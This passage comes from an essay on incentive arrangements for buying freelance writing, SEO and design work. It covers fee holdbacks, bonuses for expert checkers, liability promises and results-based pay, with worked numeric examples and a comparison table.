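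Clients can hold back part of the fee until they see the real outcome. Suppose a shop orders a $100 article, and the writer can save $50 by skipping the fact-checking. The shop has a 40% chance of finding out within six months. If the writer doesn't expect more work from the shop, it would have to hold back at least $125 to make skipping unprofitable, which is more than the whole fee. If a cheap AI check raised the chance of detection to 70%, the amount would fall to about $71. Few writers would let a new client hold back even that much, because the client might keep the money unfairly.

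Experts can judge sooner and catch faults that outcomes don't reveal, but someone has to make sure they keep checking carefully. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows why this gets harder as AI improves. Suppose careful reading costs a checker $2 worth of effort per article and catches every error, and the checker earns a bonus for each article that ends up correct. If 20% of AI drafts contain an error, careful reading raises the chance of a bonus by 20 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $10. If 1% do, the bonus has to be at least $200. The paper proves that any payment based only on accuracy has this problem, including payments based on random spot checks or agreement with other checkers.

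For ordinary articles this may not matter much. If an error costs the shop $150 and 1% of drafts have one, careful reading prevents an average loss of $1.50 per draft, which is less than the $2 of effort it takes. The problem is serious when errors are rare but very expensive, such as a logo that infringes a trademark. A client could then plant known errors among the drafts to quickly catch a checker who stops reading.

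Expert judgement is usually too expensive for a single small order. An AI developer can spread the cost over millions of users, as the chair manufacturer could with its research, but like the manufacturer, it has little reason to pay for improvements that users wouldn't notice.

### Which arrangements suit which work

These arrangements differ in what the client has to observe, and in whether anyone else can do the observing.

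| Arrangement | What the client has to observe | Who could observe it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Liability, verifiability and reputation | That the work failed, what the seller did, or how earlier jobs turned out | A mediator, a second specialist or past clients |
| Quality labels | The label, and whether it applies to this job | An independent tester |
| Payment by results | The result, and whether the seller caused it | Analytics software, for visits and sales |
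| Information markets | Almost nothing before buying | The client's AI and rival sellers |
| Later or expert judgement | The outcome, or the expert's verdict | The expert |

A small shop can rarely pay a writer by sales, because it has too few visitors for sales to distinguish a good article from a mediocre one. Making the writer liable for factual errors is more practical. The writer could promise to correct any error that the shop reports within a year and to refund the fee if the error is serious. A careless writer would lose much more under this promise than a careful one, provided somebody finds the errors, so it works best with an AI check or an occasional expert review. Labels based on random checks would help clients choose a writer.

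Clients can measure the results of SEO, but those results arrive late and depend partly on Google. A shop could ask for a list of every change and its own access to Search Console, then pay part of the fee after six or twelve months, based on sales from search. The specialist would charge more for taking on the risk of a Google update. The contract could also require the specialist to refund the fee if Google penalises pages they made, to discourage methods that bring quick traffic and a later penalty. If the site may need rebuilding, the shop could pay one specialist to diagnose it and another to do the work, so that the first gains nothing by recommending too much or too little. Information markets would suit that diagnosis well, if they turn out to work with real buyers.

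Design needs these arrangements least, because clients can see most of what they are buying. A short expert inspection catches many of the remaining faults, such as an unusable 3D model or a pixel image supplied when the client needs a vector file. The designer can accept liability for these faults, since either side can prove them by opening the file. Within design, payment by results makes most sense for advertisements, if the advertiser shows them to a random half of the audience and pays for the extra sales in that half.
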